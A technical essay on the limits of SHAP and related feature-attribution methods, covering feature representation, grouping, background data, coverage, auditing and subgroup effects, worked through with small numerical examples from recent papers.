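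Language models split text into tokens, which are often pieces of words. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of "quirky", which the language model BERT splits into "qui" and "rky". SHAP gives a value to each piece but not to the whole word, although neither piece means anything alone. If the model's output changes only when both pieces are present, SHAP splits the credit between them, as it did with the two bits in the earlier example.

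Many models represent a word, product or customer as an embedding, a list of often hundreds of learned numbers. Nobody decided what the 212th number should measure, so a reader learns almost nothing from a large SHAP value for it. The embedding's axes are also arbitrary. Suppose a model outputs the first of two embedding dimensions, both with an average of 0, and a word has the coordinates (2, 0). The SHAP values are 2 and 0. A developer could rotate the axes by 45 degrees and adjust the model's weights so that every output stays the same. The word's coordinates would then be (1.41, 1.41), and each dimension would have a SHAP value of 1.

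Principal component analysis replaces correlated columns with weighted sums of them. If income and spending are each measured in standard deviations from their averages, the first component is their sum divided by 1.41. Suppose a model outputs this component. For a borrower whose income is two standard deviations above average and whose spending is two below, the component is 0, so its SHAP value is also 0. This value is correct, but it hides that income raised the output by 1.41 and spending lowered it by the same amount. Zytek and colleagues consider such components unreadable unless the explanation lists the columns they came from.

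Ratios can also be hard to interpret. Software that generates features automatically might divide debt by income. Someone who owes 20,000 on an income of 40,000 has the same ratio as someone who owes 50,000 on an income of 100,000, and if the model uses only the ratio, both get the same SHAP value. The value doesn't show whether the debt is high or the income is low. Lenders are used to debt-to-income ratios, but if the software divided the number of phone calls by the square of the account's age, it would be hard to say what a high number meant.

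One-hot encoding turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model with the columns "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no". Its explanation of a low cancer risk may credit the patient both for being a non-smoker and for not being a smoker. Zytek and colleagues found that the wording of such features, for example "role of child is sibling is FALSE", also confused the people who had to use them.

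### What makes a feature interpretable, and for whom

Social workers who screened reports of possible child abuse had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. The score came from a linear regression with more than 400 features, all chosen by hand and written in ordinary language. Even so, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents significantly lowered a child's risk score, and could not understand why.

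From this and four other projects, Zytek and colleagues drew up a list of separate properties that a feature can have. "x12" is not *readable*. "log(humidity)" is readable but may not be *understandable*, because few people reason about the logarithm of humidity. The missing birth dates are understandable but not *meaningful*, because users see no reason why they would be linked to the outcome. A feature is *trackable* if users can trace it back to the raw data. Zytek and colleagues found this important when they showed six clinicians SHAP values for predictions of complications after heart surgery. Summary features such as the average heart rate were harder to interpret than the original signal.

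A developer who suspects an error wants to see the features exactly as the model receives them, because someone may have rescaled a column or filled in its missing values incorrectly. People who use the model to make decisions, or who are affected by those decisions, usually need the original values. Zytek and colleagues therefore recommend transforming features back for these users, for example by undoing the scaling or by writing "gender: male" instead of "gender is male: TRUE".

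Undoing the scaling of a feature doesn't change its SHAP values. A car's rescaled horsepower determines its actual horsepower, so every expected output in Shapley's formula stays the same, and the analyst only has to change the label. Combining columns or grouping values into ranges, however, changes the calculation.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire, developed with 1,440 participants, that measures how well people think they understand a feature. It covers what the feature means and how it might relate to the outcome. Scores depend on the audience as well as the feature, since a nurse and a patient would probably rate "serum creatinine" very differently. The questionnaire relies on self-reports and does not test whether people's understanding is correct.

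In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) chose a model's features using people's ratings of how understandable each one was. They used one dataset of 7,043 telecom customers, with 19 features for predicting who would switch to another company, and another of 55,692 patients, with 24 features for predicting who smokes. About 30 people rated each feature. Even a feature named in plain words, "hearing (right)", scored comparatively low, perhaps because people did not know the units.

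For each dataset, Rossberg and colleagues trained two random forests with five features each. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five that people rated most understandable out of the eight or nine most informative. For the smoking data, the second forest used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and the liver enzyme GTP. The researchers turned the SHAP values for ten rows per dataset into short written explanations, and 60 participants chose which of two explanations they understood better.

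| | Telecom, understandable | Telecom, informative | Smoking, understandable | Smoking, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the features (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.54 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Share of actual switchers or smokers found | 80.4% | 82.4% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Times participants preferred the explanation | 185 of 300 | 115 of 300 | 200 of 300 | 100 of 300 |

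Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes. It was almost the same for both forests, so using more understandable features lowered accuracy very little. Limiting the forests to five features may have lowered it more. With all 24 features, forests for the smoking data averaged 83.1%, well above either forest in the table. There was no such loss for the telecom data.

After adjusting for differences between participants, Rossberg and colleagues estimate that people prefer the more understandable version 64.5% of the time for the telecom data and about 72% for the smoking data. But when another 59 participants rated the explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the average difference was only 1.03 points for the telecom data and 0.08 for the smoking data, and neither was statistically significant. The preference is therefore real but modest, and it reflects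 how well people felt they understood the explanations. The two explanations in each pair also described different forests, so the method can help someone who is about to build a model but cannot make an existing model's explanations clearer.

### The same model with its inputs divided differently

Even when every feature has a clear name, the scores depend on how someone divides the inputs into features. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three independent fair bits, A, B and C, are all 1. Its average output is 0.125, so for the row (1, 1, 1) SHAP divides the remaining 0.875 among the bits. They play identical roles, so each gets about 0.292.

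Now merge B and C into a single feature with four possible values. Given only A = 1, the expected output is 0.25. Given only that the merged feature is (1, 1), it is 0.5. There are two orders to average over:

- A first, then the merged feature: A gets 0.125 and the merged feature gets 0.75.
- The merged feature first, then A: the merged feature gets 0.375 and A gets 0.5.

A now has a SHAP value of 0.3125 and the merged feature has 0.5625, whereas the three original features had equal values. The model and its output have not changed.

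The merged feature has a larger value than A mainly because it contains two bits. Half of its value is 0.281, which is less than A's. Merging also raises A's value slightly, because A gets a larger share of the part of the output that the three bits contribute only together, not singly or in pairs. That part is 0.125, and A gets a third of it when there are three features and half when there are two.

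An importance ranking means little unless the reader knows what counts as one feature, and every table involves choices about that. A lender could record missed payments in one column or use separate columns for credit cards and mortgages. Missed payments might top the ranking for the first table but not for the second, though neither ranking would be wrong.

Grouping a feature's values also changes its SHAP value. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender that has rejected Ann, who is 30, and worries that the explanation will show her age as a major reason. The other three people in the data are 40, 50 and 40. If the model's output rises by 0.01 per year of age, Ann's age has a SHAP value of −0.10, because she is ten years younger than the average. The lender then sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" and replaces each age with the median of its group. Ann's age becomes 40 and the average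 becomes 42.5, so her age has a SHAP value of only −0.025.

In census data, Hwang and colleagues found a person for whom grouping ages moved age from first to fifth in the importance ranking, without any change to the model. When they retrained the model on the grouped ages in another experiment, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. The dataset has only eight features, but such a large move is possible because each one-hot column for job, race and other categories is ranked separately. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero.

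Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared the effect of changing how a feature is represented with the random variation in SHAP itself. He trained a random forest to predict who earns more than $50,000, grouped ages in six different ways without retraining it, and explained its predictions for 120 people. He kept each categorical variable as one feature, whereas one-hot encoding would have given occupation alone 15 scores. The typical change in age's SHAP value was between 2.4 and 59 times as large as the change from rerunning SHAP, but the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. The choice of grouping may therefore not affect a shortlist of reasons, but it could make a quoted figure for the size of age's effect badly wrong.

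Patel also proves that SHAP values computed this way are exactly those of the original model for a person with the replaced age, compared with background rows whose ages have also changed. Ann's second explanation therefore correctly explains the output for a 40-year-old, but the lender is wrong to present it as hers. Zytek and colleagues recommend some grouping, such as "toddler" and "teenager" in place of exact ages, because the social workers thought in those terms. An analyst can compute SHAP values from the exact age and use the familiar word only in the text, so that the explanation uses terms readers know and still applies to the actual person.

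### Scoring groups of features

When a table has hundreds of columns, it can help to score groups of them. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies Shapley's formula to groups of features instead of single features, so that all the features in a group become known together. The groups' values add up to the same total as the single features' values would. Replacing 50 features with five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion.

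A simpler approach is to compute a SHAP value for each feature and add up the values in each group. For B and C this gives 0.583, whereas groupShapley gives 0.5625. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. They can also agree when these conditions fail. In simulations with linear regressions, correlation between groups made the methods differ, but products of features from different groups did not on their own.

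The difference matters most for one-hot columns, because adding up their values is common practice. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) points out that the encoding adds players to the game, which changes the values of all the features, even those that were not encoded. Treating the columns as one unit gives the categorical feature the value it would have had without the encoding. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, compared the two approaches on a random forest that predicted income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. The two approaches ranked the four features differently in 10% of 5,000 rows. In a simulated example, the sum often had the opposite sign to the categorical feature's true value.

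*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls the sum "a common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, which divides the output among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. In the three-bit example, A gets 0.3125 and B and C get 0.281 each. Each feature still has its own value, and the values within a group add up to the group's score.

The analyst decides what goes into each group. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features that have similar meanings or are strongly correlated, and say that there is "no gold standard". They illustrate the first option with a forest that predicts car insurance claims. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, "personal information" lowered the predicted risk and "track record" raised it. These group scores are easy to follow, but "personal information" includes age,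 gender, income, marital status and whether the driver lives in a city, so a customer with a positive score for this group could not tell whether gender contributed to it.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that groups can hide the contributions of single features, and suggest that computing several explanations with different groupings may be informative. It would also help to fix the groups before computing any scores and to publish what each one contains. Otherwise an analyst can make a feature look minor by placing it in a large group with a harmless name.

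### Words, phrases and image regions

For text and images, people almost always have to build the units that SHAP scores before the result is readable. *TokenSHAP* (2024), an early adaptation of Shapley values to the prompts of large language models, scored individual tokens. Later tools use larger units. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), MExGen lets the user choose between words, phrases and sentences.

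Larger units also make the calculation easier. A text of 20 words has about a million possible sets of words, but if each word is split into two tokens, there are about a trillion sets of tokens. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that, with a fixed number of runs of the model, dividing a text too finely may make it impossible to recover an accurate explanation.

In tests by Delaunay (2026), explanations that scored whole words were about as accurate as explanations that scored the tokens the model works with. His paper, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studies a type of language model that companies began to release in September 2026. These models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and they can run on 512 versions of an input in one to three seconds. Delaunay removed the highest-scoring words or tokens from 100 inputs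 to one small model and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. The results of tests of this kind differed by at most 0.03 between words and tokens, for SHAP and for the other methods he tried.

How he removed the words mattered more. In one task, deleting the words that SHAP ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.658 on average, while replacing them with a placeholder lowered it by 0.584. He attributes the gap to the placeholder, a symbol that these models never saw in training. Shuffling causes the same problem when it creates rows that cannot occur.

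In some languages, explanations need units smaller than a word. Turkish usually expresses negation with a suffix inside the verb, so a score for the whole verb cannot separate the action from its negation. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) splits words into their meaningful parts, and the negation suffixes received strong scores of their own.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose how to group words into features. In one example, a language model correctly declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer. When each sentence received one score, two sentences stood out, one about the chef's steak tartare and one about the customer's taste in steak. The user then separated out shorter phrases and found high scores for the tartare, for the fact that it is the only dish, and for the customer's dislike of raw meat. In a small study, four experts preferred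 explanations with user-drawn groups in 64% of comparisons, against 8% for a version of SHAP that groups words automatically.

Users who can redraw the units may keep adjusting them until the explanation matches the reasoning they expected. Boyle and colleagues guard against this with a fidelity score, which measures how quickly the model's answer changes as the program removes the highest-scoring phrases. The score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 in the restaurant example. Part of the rise may come from the shorter units, since a few key words make up less of the text than two full sentences.

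For images, the usual solution is to divide the picture into regions of similar neighbouring pixels and hide whole regions at a time. A region that covers a dog's ear is much easier to discuss than 500 pixels. Zytek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to recognise an object from only the most important regions that either other people or SHAP had selected. The regions people selected were not necessarily more helpful than those SHAP selected. Like pixels, regions show only where the model responded. As with the three bits, their ranking also depends on how the features are divided. If the software draws the dog as four regions and the lawn as one, the lawn may rank first even if the dog as a whole matters more.

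### Whether the model uses the concepts

A more ambitious approach is to score concepts, such as stripes or negation, instead of parts of the input. A sparse autoencoder can be used to find these concepts. It is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name these features.

A learned concept may mean a great deal to a reader but play no part in the model's answer, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does next. Pixels and words don't raise this problem because they are inputs to the model, so hiding one tests the model directly, even if a single pixel means nothing to a reader. SHAP can't show whether the original model uses a concept if it is applied to a second, simpler model trained on the concepts.

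*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checked SHAP values for 116 such features by strengthening or weakening the features inside the language model and measuring the effect. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its effect was 0.26 with a linear model on top of the features and 0.28 with a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was close to zero with the linear model and not statistically significant with the network. The linear model's own weights correlated better with direction, at 0.41, possibly because a SHAP value, unlike a weight, changes sign when the feature falls below its average.

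On this evidence, SHAP can help researchers choose which concepts to test first. To find out whether a concept raises or lowers the output, they have to change it inside the model and observe the result.

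## How much of the data an explanation covers

An explanation's coverage is the share of the data for which it holds, and a SHAP value doesn't show how large that share is. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her income of £40,000 raised her score by 0.1. She can't tell from this whether the same income would raise the score of someone with more debt. It would raise that score by the same amount in an additive model, but in a model with interactions it might make no difference or lower the score.

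### Rules that include their own limits

An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "if the credit score is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a rule *A* for a row *x* by two numbers:

precision(A) = share of the rows satisfying A that get the same prediction as x

coverage(A) = share of all rows that satisfy A

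Their algorithm adds conditions one at a time and runs the model on sampled rows that meet them. It picks the rule with the widest coverage among those it finds with a precision of at least 95%. An anchor resembles the guarantees that Marques-Silva and Huang use, but allows a few exceptions.

In the two-bit model, whose output is 1 only if both bits are 1, the anchor for the row (1, 0) is "X₂ = 0", which has a precision of 100% and covers half the data. The anchor for (1, 1) has to include both bits and covers a quarter of the data. The SHAP value of X₁ is +0.125 for (1, 0) and +0.375 for (1, 1). A reader who sees only one of these values can't tell that it changes with X₂.

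Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people predict a model's output better when an explanation states which cases it covers. They asked 26 students to predict what a model would do with new cases, and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Some saw anchors and others saw explanations from LIME, which, like SHAP, gives each feature a number without stating which cases it applies to. The first model predicted who earns more than $50,000. After one LIME explanation, students answered for 89% of the cases and got 68% of those right. After one anchor, they answered for 43% of the cases and got all of those right.

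The advantage varied. After a second explanation of the same model, accuracy was 90% with LIME and 87% with anchors. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation. After two, accuracy was 73% with LIME and 96% with anchors.

Anchors often cover little of the data. For three kinds of model, the average anchor covered 8% to 11% of the people in the income data, 1% to 7% of the released prisoners and 17% to 29% of the loans. Coverage is lowest near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the row changes the prediction. One man's predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and education. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case, although readers may still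 apply it to the wrong people.

For tabular data, a rule that lists every value in a row always guarantees the prediction, even if it covers no other row. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that explanations which pick out part of a text or molecule don't have this fallback. If a review consists of the single word "great", no phrase from it can guarantee a positive prediction, because the negative review "not great" contains the same word. The researchers found similar conflicts in nine of ten datasets of texts, proteins and molecules. In one dataset, 14% of the molecules were part of a larger molecule with the opposite label.

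### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Even a correct explanation can leave a model's behaviour on other rows completely open if it doesn't state the range of data it covers. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

They start with the set of models that fit what the reader already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree. Once the reader sees the prediction for a row, only the models that make this prediction remain possible. Call this set F_predict. Once the reader also sees the explanation, only the models that would have produced the same explanation remain. Call this smaller set F_explain. The explanation is *informative* if

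R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. To calculate it, one draws *n* random rows, labels each of them +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over many such draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one model in it has a complexity of 0.

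The definition requires lower complexity, not just fewer models, because an explanation can rule out models without being useful. For example, the slope of a decision tree's output is zero everywhere except at its splits, so learning that the slope is zero at a row rules out only the trees that split exactly there.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values are never informative about decision trees of unlimited depth if the features are continuous. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for rows that share at least one exact value with her row. Other applicants will almost never match her income or debt to the last decimal place. Her SHAP values are therefore compatible with any scores for 1,000 other applicants, because a deep enough tree can have a separate tiny leaf for each of them, with any output, and its outputs elsewhere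 can be adjusted to keep her SHAP values the same.

The same holds for additive models whose terms are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each term's contribution exactly. If the income term can jump at any point, knowing its value at £40,000 does not help predict its value at £41,000.

A limit on depth changes this. Suppose a tree has one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1. For a row at 0.1 the output is 1 and the SHAP value is 0.5, so the average output must be 0.5. If the tree has only one split, its output is 1 on this row's side and lower on the other. For the average to be 0.5, the split must lie between 0.1 and 0.75. The reader therefore learns that every row above 0.75 has an output below 0.45. A tree with unlimited splits could reach the same average in countless ways.

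The other repair is to state a region in which the explanation is stable. Günther and colleagues add a radius *r* and a number δ to the explanation, with the guarantee that

difference between the explanations of y and z ≤ δ × distance between y and z

for any two points *y* and *z* within *r* of the row. They prove that this makes slopes informative about smooth models with limited slopes. If a model of one feature has a slope of 2 at a row and δ is 1, then moving 0.5 to the right within the region must raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Without the guarantee, the slope could change immediately next to the row.

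They do not prove this result for SHAP, but a similar one should hold. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so if they hardly change within a region, the prediction can't change much there either. For a tree, such a region could not cross a split that changes the prediction.

The theorem about deep trees applies only when their depth is unlimited. Günther and colleagues' positive result holds for any fixed limit on depth, including 30, and every trained tree has a finite depth. However, a tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, and their proof then uses samples of at least a billion rows, so the information may be too slight to matter. Their definition covers whether an explanation is informative, but not how informative it is. The proof for SHAP also relies on continuous features, because people often share the same value of a yes-or-no feature.

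The definition is also very strict. An anchor with 100% precision is informative even about unlimited trees, but one with 95% precision is not, because its exceptions could include any 1,000 rows that someone happens to check. Yet someone who knows the 95% anchor can predict the model's decision for a random row in the anchor's range with 95% accuracy.

One could also object that a SHAP value is only supposed to explain one prediction. Günther and colleagues reply that SHAP calculates its values by running the model on other rows, so it is fair to judge the method by what it reveals about those rows. This is a good reply to people who use SHAP to learn how a model behaves in general, but not to those who only want to explain a single prediction.

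### How much data it takes to check an explanation

Other people can test an explanation when it includes a region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data the test requires. The auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their letters from a lender. The auditor cannot run the model, but sees a random sample of people, the decision about each person, and an explanation for each decision. Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations have an error rate above some limit.

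To check one explanation, the auditor has to find other people in the region it covers and count how often the rule and the model disagree. If the region covers 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 people will include about ten from that region. If it covers one person in a million, the auditor needs a sample of a million to expect one.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor cannot, in general, get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Let λ be the share of the population that the smallest region covers. Unless the sample size is roughly proportional to 1/λ, every auditing method fails at least a third of the time on some model and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of about that order, so coverage mainly determines how much data an audit needs.

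The share of people a region covers tends to fall rapidly as a model gains features. Suppose the features are independent and a region includes the middle half of the population on each one. The region covers 50% of people with 1 feature, about 0.1% with 10, and about one in a million with 20.

An explainer could choose wider regions, but a simple rule may then no longer match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule on a ball around it either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features, this is about one row in 20,000, and with 20 it is less than one in a billion. They designed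 this example to be difficult, so it doesn't show how small the regions are for a typical credit model. An anchor that covers 10% of a table of loans is easy to check with a few thousand rows.

SHAP falls outside these theorems because it has no region and no rule for the auditor to test. Applicants can check that their SHAP values add up to the gap between their score and the average score, but invented values could have the same total. An auditor who can run the model can create test rows inside a region instead of waiting for real people to appear there, and with the background data can also recalculate the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need this kind of access.

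### Averages that hide a small group

A global score covers the whole dataset, but it gives every row equal weight, so a feature that matters enormously to a few people can have a low score. Consider the model

f = x · g + 0.02z

where *x* and *z* are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and *g* is 1 for 1% of people and 0 for everyone else. All three are independent. The table gives the size of each feature's SHAP value, ignoring its sign.

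| Feature | The 99% with g = 0 | The 1% with g = 1 | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.0100 |
| g | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.0099 |
| z | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0200 |

In a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, *z* ranks first, with a bar twice as long as *x*'s. But for the 1%, changing *x* moves the output by 2, while changing *z* moves it by 0.04. If the 1% were applicants with a rare type of income, the model's output for them would depend almost entirely on *x*.

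About half of the score for *x* comes from people outside this group. For them, *x* makes no difference to the output, but SHAP still gives it 0.005 because learning *x* slightly changes the expected output while *g* is unknown.

Permutation importance instead ranks *x* above *z*. If the true outcome equals *f*, shuffling *x* raises the average squared error by 0.02, and shuffling *z* raises it by 0.0008. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the small group counts for more. But if fewer than one person in 2,500 belonged to the group, permutation importance would also rank *z* above *x*.

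A summary plot would show the large values of *x* as a few dots far from the centre, but a reader could miss them among thousands of others. Calculating the scores separately for the people with *g* = 1 is more reliable, but an analyst can do this only after discovering that *g* defines a group. The next section covers methods for finding such groups.

### Whether a low score justifies dropping a feature

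Analysts often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to remove. In the model above, removing *x* because of its low score would make the output wrong by 1 for every member of the small group. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this practice can go wrong even if a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero in every row.

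In one example with two features, the data lie on a ring. The model's output clearly varies with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point. This happens because marginal SHAP also runs the model away from the ring, where no data occur, and the model's outputs there were chosen to make the SHAP value zero.

A table with three kinds of applicant can show the same effect. Let x₁ be 1 for a good credit record, −1 for a bad one and 0 for no record, and let x₂ be 1 if the applicant has a record and 0 otherwise. The model is f = x₁(4x₂ − 3), which equals x₁ for all three kinds of applicant.

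| Applicant | Share | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record (1, 1) | 25% | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bad record (−1, 1) | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No record (0, 0) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the applicant with a good record, if x₁ = 1 comes first, the expected output falls from 0 to −1, because half of the background rows have x₂ = 0 and the model outputs −3 for the impossible combination of a good record and no record. If x₂ comes first, the expected output stays at 0 and x₁ then raises it to 1, so the two contributions of x₁, −1 and +1, cancel.

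The scores are reversed. An analyst could replace this model with f = x₁, which ignores x₂, without changing the prediction for any real record, but no model could tell good records from bad ones without x₁.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to drop if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of values the features can take individually, including combinations that never occur. Their practical fix is to shuffle each column independently, then calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using those same rows as background data. In the credit example, this raises the mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ from 0 to 0.5.

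They also prove a result for scores that are small but not zero. If a model has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's score on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature satisfies

average squared difference from the model < d² · ε

This bound is weak for models with many features. With 20 features and a score of 0.001, the bound is 0.4, which is weaker than the maximum squared difference of 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 guarantees. A similar result holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error. That result doesn't depend on how close Kernel SHAP comes to the exact SHAP values.

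The bound also limits only an average over shuffled rows, so the difference can still be large for small groups or even for all real rows. Suppose two columns are identical and have 100 equally common values. Their values match in every real row but in only 1% of shuffled rows. An average squared difference of 0.01 could then mean a difference of 1 for every real row and 0 for the shuffled rows whose values don't match.

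Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't estimate how often trained models behave like the ones in their examples, and they say better methods exist for choosing which features to remove. An analyst can test whether to drop a feature by training a model without it and comparing the two models' predictions on new rows, overall and within any group that matters.

### The background data determine the question

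A SHAP value compares a prediction with the model's average output over the background data, so changing the background changes the comparison. Merrick and Taly make this point in their 2019 paper *The Explanation Game*, which shares its title with the later paper on nuSHAP. They imagine a moving company whose model recommends applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The table gives marginal SHAP values for the model's recommendation of a man who lifts well, computed with four different backgrounds.

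| Background | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Only the men who don't lift well | 0 | 1 |
| Only the women | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four combinations, equally often | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All four rows are correct. Lifting is the whole reason the model recommended him and not the other men. He differs from the women in both features, and the model requires both.

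Merrick and Taly prove that the SHAP values for a mixed background are the average of the values computed against each background row alone. Being male therefore gets a value of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 when the background includes all applicants. The model never recommends a woman, but the value is small because only 10% of the applicants are women. If the company used only men as background data, it could truthfully report that being male contributed nothing.

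*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of background makes little difference as long as the rows follow the same distribution as the training data, and it warns about backgrounds that someone has deliberately skewed. This is compatible with Merrick and Taly's example, because two large random samples of the same applicants will give nearly the same values. But this argument doesn't settle whether the full population is the right comparison.

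Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, argue that a single baseline for a whole area is often unsuitable. They studied how well 779 communities in Beijing coped with the extreme rainstorm of July 2023, using a separate random forest for each community, trained mostly on its neighbours. With a single baseline, a community whose predicted resilience is far above the average tends to get large SHAP values for many features. A reader could wrongly conclude that the community is unusually sensitive to all of them, when it starts from a higher level. They therefore compare each community with nearby ones and give closer neighbours more weight.

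This answers a useful question for local planners, but it hides whatever the neighbours have in common. If every village in a valley had 700 mm of rain, rainfall would get a SHAP value of about zero in all of them, even if it caused most of the damage. In one of the study's main findings, Zhao and colleagues report that a standard measure of similarity between neighbouring communities was on average 66% lower for SHAP values than for the features themselves. They interpret this as evidence that resilience works differently from place to place, but subtracting a local average removes much of what neighbours share, so some of the difference would probably appear even if resilience worked the same way in every community.

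### When the population changes

Scores can also change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. In the model f = x · g + 0.02z, the mean absolute SHAP value of *x* always equals the share of people with *g* = 1. If this group grows from 1% to 10% of the population and the analyst updates the background data, the score for *x* rises from 0.01 to 0.10, overtaking the score for *z*, which stays at 0.02.

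Conversely, the scores can reveal a change that does not show up in the predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is originally spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The two features then swap ranges. The distribution of the predictions does not change, so someone who monitored only the predictions would miss the swap.

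With the old background data, the SHAP values are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5. Before the swap, both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25. Afterwards, both means are 1 because x₁ is now always above its old average and x₂ is always below it. If the analyst also replaces the background data with new rows, both means return to 0.25 and no longer show the change. The old background is therefore better for detecting a shift, and the new one for explaining how a person's prediction compares with those of current applicants.

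Shapley's formula can also explain why a model's average prediction has changed. *ShapShift* (2026) treats changes in the composition of the population as the players, instead of the features of one row. Suppose a loan model approves 80% of applicants with a job and 30% of those without one. If the share with a job rises from 60% to 80%, the approval rate rises from 60% to 70%, entirely because of that change. When several such shares change at once, *ShapShift* divides the total change in the average prediction among them. For a tree, it takes the groups from the tree's splits. For other models, it first fits a tree that approximates the model.

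## Subgroups that a model treats differently

A model can use the same feature in opposite ways for two groups of people. For example, a longer loan might raise the predicted risk for borrowers with irregular incomes and lower it for everyone else. A chart of SHAP values or forest importances can look the same for this model as for one that treats both groups alike.

### Two models with the same chart

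Let *x* and *g* each be −1 or 1 with equal chance, independently of each other, and compare two models:

additive model: f = 0.5x + 0.5g

product model: f = x · g

In the additive model, raising *x* from −1 to 1 always raises the output by 1. In the product model, the same change raises the output by 2 for people with *g* = 1 and lowers it by 2 for people with *g* = −1.

| Row (x, g) | Additive output | SHAP values of x and g | Product output | SHAP values of x and g |
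|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.5, +0.5 | 1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | +0.5, −0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1 | +0.5, +0.5 |

Every SHAP value has a magnitude of 0.5, so each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 in both models. In the product model, SHAP assigns each feature half of the output, as in the product of features that Kumar and colleagues consider.

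Forest importances don't distinguish the two models either. Suppose the true outcome equals the model's output. In the additive case, the outcome has a variance of 0.5, and splitting on either feature reduces it by 0.25. In the product case, the variance is 1, and the first split removes none of it while the second removes all of it. A single tree therefore gives one feature an importance of 0 and the other an importance of 1. The order of the splits is random, so each feature's importance averages 0.5 over many trees. As a percentage, each feature's importance is 50% in both models.

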